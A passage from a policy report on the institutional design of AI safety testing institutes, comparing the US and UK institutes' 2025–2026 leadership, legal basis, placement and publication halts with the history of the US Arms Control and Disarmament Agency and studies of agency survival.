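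Others have criticised how much the order leaves to the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The article proposes that government-funded research centres, such as the one MITRE runs for national security, check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra check would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. The proposal would strengthen NIST's position without making the institute check the NSA.

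Presidents handed negotiations to other people even though ACDA had a legal claim to lead on arms control. Trump's order gives the institute no guaranteed role, so the institute could lose its part in the framework without any change to the order.

### Three directors in four months

The institute had its worst leadership troubles just as the government began to need it. In April 2026 a new director took the job and lost it within days. Chris Fall replaced him and stayed for about three months. His resignation became public on 20 July, 12 days before the agencies' deadline for designing the new testing process.

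Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman would be acting head. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as its own director only on 6 July. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and now had to learn to run NIST, a large measurement laboratory, while also looking after the institute. He was still doing both jobs in November, and the Associated Press reported that other staff had also left.

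The arrangement has the advantage of giving the institute's acting head a place in the discussions, because he is also NIST's director and the June order requires consultation with the director. But he now speaks for both the institute and the body above it. If their interests differ over staff or over whether to publish an awkward result, nobody of his rank is responsible only for the institute.

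ACDA also shared its head with the State Department in its last months, but the government had already decided to merge the agency into the department. No similar plan for the American institute has become public, and departments often use an acting head to fill a vacancy. The arrangement would be more worrying if it lasted into 2027.

It isn't clear why the April appointment collapsed or why Fall left. One possible explanation for the general disorder, suggested by the timing, is that leaders had little reason to fight over a small office in the Commerce Department until Mythos made more of them care about dangerous AI. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute about six months before October, or around April. ACDA's history offers some support for this explanation, since Nixon cut that agency just after the SALT I agreements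 had made its work important.

### The third American name

Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives. The order made "Super Intelligence" the preferred term for AI in official documents across the federal government (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

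The institute's new name followed within two weeks, apparently without a separate announcement. NIST had changed the title of its general AI page to *Super intelligence* by the next day, and Reuters was calling the institute CAISSI by 12 October. On 16 October, a press release from the NSA (2026) used the institute's new name and referred to the NSA's own "Super Intelligence Security Center". The two bodies and the government's cybersecurity agency were publishing joint advice on preparing for AI incidents.

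This renaming was therefore not a sign of political trouble, and outsiders can learn much less from it than from Lutnick's. In 2025 Lutnick singled out the institute, criticised its past and revised its mission. In 2026 the institute changed its name along with everyone else, and NIST kept its list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A more important change came the week after the order, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Clayton was also to coordinate AI policy across the government. The force was better known than the institute and had much closer access to the President. When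 the Associated Press asked about the institute in November, the White House pointed to the new force.

### The British institute in late 2026

The British institute has had a calmer time. It has worked under at least three prime ministers, from both main parties, and has kept its 2025 name. Its standing rose when it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Its worst moment that autumn was a 17-day loss of access to new American models, caused by a decision in Washington rather than by British politics.

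The British institute still has no law of its own. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. The clearest answer so far came from the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

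The institute has the prime minister's attention, but the prime minister is in no hurry to protect it by law. That position is comfortable while concern is high, but a later prime minister with other priorities could move the institute out of the Cabinet Office as easily as this government moved it in.

### How hard a test was it?

The American lull lasted about 15 months, from Trump's return to office in January 2025 to the arrival of Mythos in April 2026. The dates are less clear in Britain, because ministers kept describing AI as a security risk. Both organisations survived and continued testing models.

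The American institute faced a serious threat while it was still young. Within about a month, a new president revoked the order that had led to its founding, its director left, and reports of dismissals circulated. ACDA was established by law and was more than 11 years old before Nixon's cuts. The institute had no such law and depended on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's willingness to keep it. He renamed it by press release and could have closed it the same way.

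But 15 months is short compared with ACDA's decline, which took three decades and included several recoveries that must have looked permanent to its staff. Specialists can wait out a bad year, and agreements with companies don't lapse that quickly. A lull of five or ten years would include several budget rounds and at least one more election, and many of the people who knew how to run the tests would have left.

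The 2025 lull was also mild. The administration disliked the language of AI safety but wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and developers wanted an office to deal with in Washington. Neither institute has yet faced a government that has lost interest in AI risks altogether, or one that sees the institute's findings as a threat to an industry it wants to help. Either would be a much harder test.

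## Choosing the legal basis: executive decision or statute

Political scientists have tracked several hundred American agencies and found that those with a statute lasted noticeably longer. ACDA, however, spent much of its 38 years in decline despite having a statute throughout, and the American AI institute kept most of its work through the 2025 lull without ever having one. Three bodies are too few to show whether a statute is worth the trouble of passing.

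### From an announcement to a detailed law

The quickest way to create an institute is for a minister or department to announce it, as the British government and the US Commerce Department did in 2023. A later officeholder can close or rename it the same way.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds departments, so a Commerce Secretary could not close a body that an order required, but the next president can revoke the order with a signature.

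Congress can also fund a body by name in an appropriations act. It did something like this for the American institute in fiscal 2026, when it appropriated "up to" a set sum, according to Roll Call. An appropriation is a law, but it usually lasts for one year, so its supporters have to win it again every year, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force if Congress can't agree. The words "up to" also suggest a ceiling on spending, with no minimum.

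A statute that names the body is much harder to undo than an executive decision. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, lists whom an opponent must persuade: the committees that wrote the law, the committees that fund the agency, majorities in both chambers, and the president. If the body has no statute, an opponent needs to persuade only the president. Lewis adds that the committees that wrote the law tend to look after the agency. ACDA benefited from this in 1983, when Congress authorised more money than the administration had asked for.

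The strongest basis is a statute that lists the body's duties and the reports it must make. If the law protects only the body's name, a government can keep the name and move the work elsewhere. Listing duties does not guarantee that the body will get to perform them, as ACDA found when presidents chose other negotiators, but it gives legislators a standard they can cite when they object and can later tighten.

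| Legal basis | Who can end the body | Who can rename it | Consents needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The minister or department head | The same | One |
| Executive order | The president | The president | One |
| Appropriations line | The department, or Congress by not renewing the money | Usually the department | One |
| Statute naming the body | Congress and the president | Congress and the president | Three: House, Senate, president |
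| Statute with duties and reports | Congress and the president | Congress and the president | Three, and three more to drop a duty lawfully |

Congress can enact a statute without the president's consent if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

American statutes protect agencies better today than they did when Congress created ACDA. For much of the period from 1945 to the early 1980s, presidents could send Congress a reorganisation plan that took effect unless Congress objected in time. That power lapsed after a Supreme Court decision in 1983, and a president must now persuade Congress to pass a law to reorganise an agency.

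A statute offers less protection in Britain, where the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons and can repeal earlier governments' laws. Lewis cites the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that formal structures are weak protection in two-party parliamentary systems. Politicians there do better to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them, so that a reversal is painful.

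### What the survival studies found

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman tested this idea in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. But Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this comparison missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, and so undercounted short-lived agencies. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments.

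Lewis used the official directory of the American government to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 per cent (printed as 62 in the article), had ended. He then estimated how different conditions changed an agency's chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference between the two. Lewis estimated in a 2004 article that a statutory origin improved an agency's chance of survival by 10 to 15 percentage points over 15 years and by 20 to 30 points over 50 years, after controlling for the agency's type of work, its size and the politics at the time of its creation.

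Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, divided the executive group further and found that agencies created by a president's executive order fared worst. Their estimates imply that, compared with those agencies, agencies created by departmental order had about a third less risk of termination each year, and agencies created by statute about two-thirds less. The departmental estimate is less certain, but it is surprising because a president's order ranks above a department's. Perhaps a presidential order attracts the next president's attention. That would fit what happened in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day but left alone the institute that the Commerce Department had set up.

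Other protections helped too. Lewis estimated that agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 25 per cent for other agencies, though the evidence for this was weaker than for a statute. Rules that reserve some seats for the other party more than doubled the chance of lasting that long. Agencies outside the White House's normal budget review had nearly a 60 per cent chance, against 20 per cent for the rest, but this group includes government corporations and congressional offices, which a testing institute inside a department could hardly copy. Boards and commissions without such protections did worse than agencies with a single head.

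Lewis thinks independence from the president helps an agency last for two reasons. The first is that laws are hard to repeal. The second is that an agency that presidents can't easily redirect stays closer to what the average member of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He assumed the second reason and could not test it, because nobody has a good measure of each agency's policies. If he is right, a statute loses much of its value once Congress stops caring about the agency, which is roughly what happened to ACDA in the 1990s.

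All the studies find that changes of power endanger agencies, but they differ on which changes matter most. In Lewis's 2002 results, an agency's yearly risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. The American institute faced both conditions in 2025. By these estimates, its risk was about three times that of a similar agency under divided government and a president from the same party as the one who was in office at its creation.

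A new majority in the House made no clear difference to agencies by itself, but Congress seems to matter more for government programmes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reported that cuts, changes and closures were more common when control of Congress switched parties. The two findings are compatible because programmes depend on Congress for their rules and money, while a president can reorganise many agencies alone.

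The British evidence gives less reason to hope that good work will protect an institute. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed Britain's executive agencies, which run services at some distance from ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew heavy media attention. An agency's record against its targets made no clear difference to its survival, and the replacements performed no better. Conservatives created the UK institute and Labour ministers kept and promoted it, so it has fared better than this pattern would predict.

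An agency's risk of closure also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis excluded temporary bodies and re-examined 398 agencies, 57 per cent of which had ended. The risk started low, peaked at about five years and then fell unevenly, although their conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate of the peak, so the timing is uncertain. An older theory, which they trace to the economist Anthony Downs, held that the risk is highest just after an agency's birth and then falls steadily. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians wait until they have seen an agency fail or disobey a few times, because closing it is expensive and practically irreversible. They therefore also predicted that large budget deficits would protect agencies, since closures cost money in the short run, and the data supported this.

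Both AI institutes turned three in November 2026. If they follow this pattern, the years when they are most at risk are still to come. They will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election.

Two gaps in Lewis's data are reasons for some caution about the benefit of a statute. He left out research institutions and any office too small for the government's directory, so his data might not have covered an AI testing institute. He also had no measure of how much organised support each agency had. Strong supporters help an agency get a statute and also help it survive without one, so some of the apparent benefit probably comes from them rather than the law.

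### Turning yearly risk into years of life

A small yearly risk of ending becomes a large one over many years. If a body has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The first two rates below are illustrative, and the others come from the studies.

| Yearly chance of ending | Source of the rate | Chance of lasting 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustrative | 86% |
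| 3% | Illustrative | 63% |
| 3.9% | All agencies in Lewis's 2002 data | 55% |
| 2.6% | Rough estimate for statutory agencies | 67% |
| 5.2% | Rough estimate for executive creations | 45% |

The 3.9 per cent is 251 endings divided by the 6,477 agency-years that Lewis analysed. The last two rates come from splitting that average, assuming that statutory agencies ran half the risk of the others and accounted for half of the agency-years, as they did in Carpenter and Lewis's very similar data. The resulting 22-point gap is larger than the 10 to 15 points in Lewis's 2004 article. One likely reason is that statutory agencies often also have fixed terms and other protections, which Lewis counted separately.

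Programmes look about as fragile. In a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised Berry, Burden and Howell as finding that programmes have a 4 to 5 per cent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of their first ten years. At that rate, only 60 to 66 per cent would survive the decade unchanged.

A constant rate is a simplification, because the risk jumps after some elections and varies with an agency's age. The definition of an ending in these studies is a bigger problem. Lewis did not count a simple change of name or a move to a new parent department as an ending. By his definition, both AI institutes still exist, and so did ACDA throughout its decline. His data stop in December 1997, so ACDA would count as a survivor.

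Carpenter and Lewis considered this objection. They accepted that a government can leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget, but excluded such cases, partly because they thought them rare and partly because formal closure often follows. ACDA formally closed 26 years after Nixon's cuts, so their approach would count the damaged agency as a success for all that time.

Suppose a statutory institute has a 1 per cent chance each year of being abolished and a separate 4 per cent chance of permanently losing its influence. After 15 years, it would have an 86 per cent chance of still existing, but only a 47 per cent chance of still existing and having influence. These rates are invented, and lost influence can return, as it did for ACDA after some of its bad periods. But a founder who worries only about abolition may be preparing for the smaller risk.

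The studies can also exaggerate failure. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. Lewis's method counts these as four terminations, even though a stronger agency took over the work. He notes that the government nearly always transfers a closed agency's functions to another body.

### The House bill

The American institute may soon be established by statute. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do this by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" but keeping the initials CAISI. Unlike the earlier names, this one could not be changed by a Commerce Secretary's press release. It would be the institute's fourth name, because the committee voted three months before Trump's order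 brought "Super Intelligence" into official use.

The vote was easy partly because the committee put off the difficult questions. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the institute's funding, saying the bill provided too little for its responsibilities, and then withdrew it. He did the same with an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill".

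A designer should check which body a law assigns each duty to. On the same day, the committee approved several related bills that would assign AI work to NIST, the parent body. One would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, and another would have it develop resources for documenting AI models. If these bills became law, they would protect the work, but NIST could assign it to any of its offices. To protect the institute as well, Congress would have to assign duties to it by name.

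On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft ran to 269 pages, and the sponsors wanted public comments before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would put the institute into law but would also override many state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft drew immediate criticism, including a safety group's view, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

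In July, House members took some of the draft's safety provisions and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A separate bill seems sensible for the institute as well. Including a small provision in a large package can help it become law, but a dispute over another part of the package can also delay it. For months, a dispute about abortion held up the provisions that abolished ACDA.

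No vote by the full House on the institute's bill had been reported by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Obernolte would then have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee. The unanimous vote suggests that he could, but it is weak evidence of how members would vote once they had to settle funding and staffing.

### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

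The UK institute's legal position is weaker than its political one. Ministers have founded, renamed and moved it without an act of Parliament, and an unfriendly minister could close it the same way. If the institute were established by statute, a determined government with a majority could still abolish it, but ministers would have to justify this in Parliament and use some of the limited time available for legislation, which is often enough to save a small body.

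The European Union's AI Office is an intermediate case. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which became law later that year, gives the office tasks but defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The duties are very secure, since removing them would require the Commission to propose a change and the European Parliament and the member governments to agree. The office itself is less secure, because the Commission could reorganise it and give the same duties to other officials. This arrangement suits a designer who cares mainly about functions, but offers much less to one who wants a distinct organisation that can speak for itself.

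South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded research centre. A month later its parliament passed a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law's article on the institute, as passed, the science minister *may* operate such a body. This gives the institute a recognised place in law and makes it easier for the minister to defend its budget. But a later minister who stopped operating it would not obviously break the law. A founder who gets a statute should check whether it says the minister "may" or "shall" operate the institute.

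### The case for staying outside the law

An institute without a statute can start quickly, as Britain's taskforce did in 2023. A bill might have spent that year in committee, and AI would have advanced by the time it passed.

A statute can also make hiring harder. The House bill, for example, would put a limit on technical experts into law, though its own sponsor already thinks the limit may be wrong. An institute without a statute can ask its department for another post. ACDA's problem was worse, because its statute let Jesse Helms keep senior posts empty by delaying confirmations.

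ACDA's experience suggests that a law need not freeze an institute's remit, as some worry it would in a fast-moving field. ACDA's 1961 law described its jobs broadly, so the agency could take on new kinds of weapons without needing a new purpose. An AI law that listed today's tests would become outdated much faster.

The most serious objection to seeking a statute is that it might give the institute a weak mandate. Legislators may agree to an institute only if it is limited to publishing voluntary advice, and they may then not return to the subject for a decade. An institute with an informal but growing role could end up worse off. This is a good reason to reject a bad bill, but a less convincing reason to avoid legislation altogether, because an institute without a statute has no guaranteed mandate to lose.

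There is also a democratic objection to independent bodies in general. Voters elect presidents partly to change policy, and every protected agency makes that harder. Lewis gives the example of Harry Truman, who as a senator in 1938 wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways so that transport would not become a "political football". As president, he found the transport agencies scattered and hard to direct, and he came to support a single department. The objection is weaker against an institute that tests and reports than against one that makes rules, because a president can ignore a test result.

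ACDA's record partly supports creating an institute by statute. Without the 1961 law, Nixon could have abolished the agency in 1973. If he had, ACDA could not have worked on the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the test ban talks, which were among its best work. The law also delayed the agency's closure, which came two years after Clinton announced the merger. But the law could not make presidents listen to the Director, fill vacancies promptly or choose people who believed in the job.

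A law that merely named the American AI institute would not have prevented its recent troubles, such as the loss of three directors and the drop in publishing. But it would have taken away the Commerce Secretary's power to close the institute in early 2025.

Founders can create an institute by executive decision, let it prove useful for a year or two, and then ask for a short law while leaders are still worried. The law should say that the government "shall" maintain the institute, name a few broad duties, and require regular reports to the legislature. It should leave staff numbers, methods and the list of risks to the institute. Timing is hard because few legislators will spend effort on the bill when concern is low, and they may prefer something grander during a crisis. ACDA's founders got their law in 1961, at the height of the Cold War. Concern about AI has been high since the spring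 of 2026, but neither AI institute has a law yet.

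## Choosing where the institute sits, whom it reports to and what it may publish

A law can establish an institute without settling whom its head answers to or who can block its reports. The United States tried three reporting lines for its disarmament work in six years, moving it from the White House to the State Department and then to a separate agency.

### Two failed homes, 1955 to 1961

President Eisenhower put responsibility for disarmament in the White House. Harold Stassen was his special assistant for disarmament from March 1955 to February 1958, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Disarmament*. Stassen's staff wrote broad studies, which became American policy once the National Security Council concurred and the President approved them.

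The trouble came when Stassen negotiated. In 1957 he promised America's European allies that he would consult them before making specific proposals to the Soviet Union. He then began private talks with the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, as Time magazine reported, and on 31 May his delegation gave the Soviets a memorandum. The French foreign minister sent a "strong objection". The embassy in London defended Stassen in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, a cable signed by Whitney. It argued that informal papers prevented misunderstandings between languages and that the French delegate had approved the talks in advance. Secretary of State Dulles (1957) was not persuaded. He wrote in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the memorandum "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure". In the State Department's *Letter From the Secretary of State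 to the President*, he later told Eisenhower that Stassen seemed to want an agreement on almost any terms. When Stassen left, his work went to the State Department.

Stassen reported to the President, but Dulles ran the embassies and received the allies' complaints. An office near the head of government can therefore lose to a senior minister if nobody has settled who does what. This is only one case, though, and Stassen made matters worse by ignoring his promise to the allies.

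Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, proposed a better version in 1960, in which an office in the President's executive staff would make arms control policy and the State Department alone would negotiate. The new Secretary of State, Christian Herter, wanted the office inside his department, and the Defense Department backed him. Herter won, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and in September 1960 the department announced the US Disarmament Administration, which reported directly to him. The Administration lasted a year before Congress transferred its staff, records and money to ACDA.

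### Why Kennedy wanted a separate agency

John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, spent five months studying how to organise the work. Graham recalled that McCloy told the Senate, in effect, that disarmament was too important to be "buried in the State Department".

Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported the bill even though his department stood to lose the work. He testified that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems that "in many respects are outside the Department's formal concerns".

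Hiring scientists might have solved Rusk's problem, but the State Department's aims would still have conflicted with the agency's. The department's main job is to keep good relations with other countries. Pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons, or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty, damages those relations, so the bureau responsible for the country will often object. Graham thought the department usually settled such disputes in favor of short-term relations. According to the Arms Control Association, Kennedy decided against putting the agency there for much the same reason. The Senate's version of the bill would still have done so, but the House version prevailed.

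Kennedy compromised by giving the Director two superiors, an arrangement often known as a "dual hat", as Koplow notes. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, explained that the Director would advise the President directly but would tell the Secretary of State when he did so and what he had said. The Director would also report directly to the Secretary and could act in the Secretary's name.

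The Act Congress passed divided the Director's two reporting lines by subject. He organised research under the President's direction and handled negotiations under the Secretary of State's. If the Director and another department could not agree on a major matter, the Act allowed but did not require a procedure for bringing his recommendation to the President, who could decide whether to set one up.

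Kennedy also intended the Director to attend National Security Council meetings on disarmament, but Congress did not make this a legal requirement until 1983. Until then, the Director's attendance depended on each president. Even a formal right to advise did not guarantee a place in meetings. By 1998 the U.S. Government Manual listed the Director as principal adviser to the National Security Adviser as well, yet the Clinton administration had been leaving ACDA out of important meetings.

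### How the agency kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty alive

The arrangement worked best in the 1960s. The State Department wanted a multilateral nuclear force, a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles under shared control and tie the European allies more closely to the United States. ACDA wanted a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The plans clashed because the Soviet Union was unlikely to sign such a treaty while Washington was offering West Germany and other allies a share in the fleet.

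ACDA's first Director, William Foster, could take the case for the treaty to the President without first winning over the State Department officials responsible for NATO, as an official inside the department would have had to do. Graham says the agency argued for the treaty almost alone within the executive branch and then led the American side in the Geneva negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association, this persistence allowed President Johnson to order the treaty's completion over the objections of major NATO allies.

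Both accounts come from friends of the agency, and nobody can test Graham's suggestion that the treaty might never have existed without ACDA. ACDA was also unusually lucky that Rusk believed in it even when it opposed his own department's plan, and that Johnson came to want the treaty. Its independence gave Johnson a second option, but he still had to choose it. When Nixon lost interest in ACDA in 1973, independence did little to help the agency.

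### Four places to put an institute

| Placement | Examples | What it protects | What it exposes the institute to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | ACDA | Its own advice, staff and budget | Isolation, with no minister who loses if it closes |
| Unit in a technical agency | US institute, in NIST | Scientific methods and a reputation for neutrality | Distance from decisions, and the aims of the department above |
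| Directorate of a policy department | US Disarmament Administration; UK institute until July 2026 | A minister's backing and a part in making policy | Pressure from the department's main goal |
| Office close to the head of government | Stassen's office; UK institute since July 2026 | Quick access to the person who decides | Political pressure, staff turnover and rivalry with ministers |

ACDA was separate from the State Department but not independent of the President, and the 1961 Act gave its Director no fixed term. Some American regulators had stronger protection because the law limited the president's power to dismiss their leaders. That protection is now less useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, on the dismissal of a commissioner, will significantly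 erode neutral oversight by independent agencies.

The Federation would rely partly on private auditors for independence. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers could no longer choose their own. This plan deals with pressure from companies better than pressure from politicians, because the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body and would have to be placed somewhere in government.

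A technical agency protects an institute only while it keeps its own experts. The June 2026 order on AI testing gave a leading role to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

An office near the head of government depends heavily on a few people. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that David Sacks was stepping back and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Both had played leading roles in making Trump's AI policy. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then coordinated the departments involved, but she left too. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the gap that followed. An institute that had relied on any of the three would have needed a new patron within months.

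The UK institute now faces a milder form of the same danger. It still relies on Prime Minister Burnham's interest in AI, but it does not depend on one adviser, because the Cabinet Office is a permanent department with its own civil servants.

### Does the Commerce Department have the State Department's problem?

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Evaluating a product can conflict with helping its maker, because a report that an American model helps people build weapons could reduce the company's sales, just as a complaint about Pakistan's nuclear programme could spoil a diplomat's negotiations.

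The conflict is in one respect worse for an AI institute, because it needs developers' permission to test most models before release, whereas the State Department did not need Pakistan's permission to read US intelligence reports. The institute and its parent department therefore both have a reason to keep companies happy. Britain had a similar arrangement until July 2026, when its institute left a department that was also responsible for promoting technology and growth.

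The conflict is also weaker because customers want to know that AI products are secure, so honest testing can help the industry sell them. In June, OpenAI called for the American institute to be strengthened, and developers have kept signing testing agreements with it. In diplomacy, by contrast, publicly accusing a country rarely improved relations with it.

The American institute's publication record is consistent with a conflict of interest but does not prove one. Under Biden, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of American models. Since 2025, its best-known evaluations have been of Chinese models, which compete with the products the department promotes. However, many of those models are openly available, and Trump's AI Action Plan made studying them part of the institute's job.

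The clearest interference with the institute's reports so far has come from White House officials concerned with security, and there is no good evidence that Commerce started it. Moving the institute out of Commerce might remove one conflict but leave it closer to the officials who interfered with its reports.

### The 2026 move towards the White House

Under the plan that Reuters relayed on 12 October 2026, the three senior officials moving from the institute to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

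On 8 November, ABC News described a looser arrangement, with informal reporting to a White House office. The two former officials who disclosed it spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the institute. The two reports are consistent, but neither establishes that the three officials had moved.

Critics see the change as political control and fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons. Others think that an office closer to the President could gain prominence and perhaps money. Their view has some merit, because the institute has little money, no permanent head and no guaranteed role under the June order, and support from the White House could help.

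The choice of managers supports the critics' view. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the institute to stop publishing evaluations in June, so the plan would put three of the institute's senior officials under someone who had already restricted what it could publish. There was also no sign of the extra money by early November. A larger budget and a return to regular publication would be good evidence for the optimists' view.

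The informality is a problem on either reading. Kennedy's Director also had two superiors, but the letter and the Act set out who directed which work and whom the Director had to inform. Nobody has published similar rules for the American institute. If Commerce wants a report released and the White House doesn't, the institute's staff have no agreed way to settle the disagreement, and Congress can't easily tell whom to blame. Where the institute sits can also affect what outsiders learn later, because American freedom-of-information law covers departments such as Commerce but not the president's closest advisers.

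For an institute that mainly tests and reports, the best of these options seems to be a place inside a technical agency, with a written right to report to the head of government. ACDA had to argue for policies that the State Department disliked, which is hard to do from inside the department. A testing institute has less need to win policy arguments, but it needs to control its methods and get its results to leaders unchanged. Its head could have the right to send findings directly to the president or prime minister, with a copy to the minister in charge. This would keep the useful part of the 1961 arrangement without requiring a separate agency. It would still fail if the leader never read the findings, which is one reason to decide separately what the institute may publish.

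### The halt in American publication

In May 2026, a page with details of the institute's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the government's website, the first sign of trouble. Reuters could not find out why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, published by ARY News).

The Wall Street Journal then reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Trump's June order into effect (Amrith Ramkumar, as cited in Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*; summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause came amid concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The institute could continue to test models and share results within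 government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

Publishing detailed evaluations poses real security risks. An attacker could learn which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system and how to get it to try. A hostile government could learn from an unreleased model's results what its rivals will soon be able to do. But these risks are a better reason to remove dangerous details than to withhold whole reports.

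On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for publishing in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role, but asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

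According to the Associated Press, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) asked for "specific justifications" for blocking the reports, removing the details of the testing agreements and ousting two directors. He wanted answers by 1 September. He also asked why the institute had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to study these and publish "as appropriate".

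The halt was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. NIST has since listed assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 (which came out a week after the Journal's story), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It has listed none of a named American model in that time.

This pattern has two plausible explanations. Attackers can download an open Chinese model and test it themselves, so secrecy achieves little and a public warning helps defenders. Officials may also find it convenient to publish bad news about foreign products but not American ones. Neither explains why results on Chinese propaganda would stop, since publishing them seems to pose little security risk and embarrass no American company.

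The White House also kept the rules for testing secret. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't see most of the results or judge whether the tests were any good.

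### Publication in Britain

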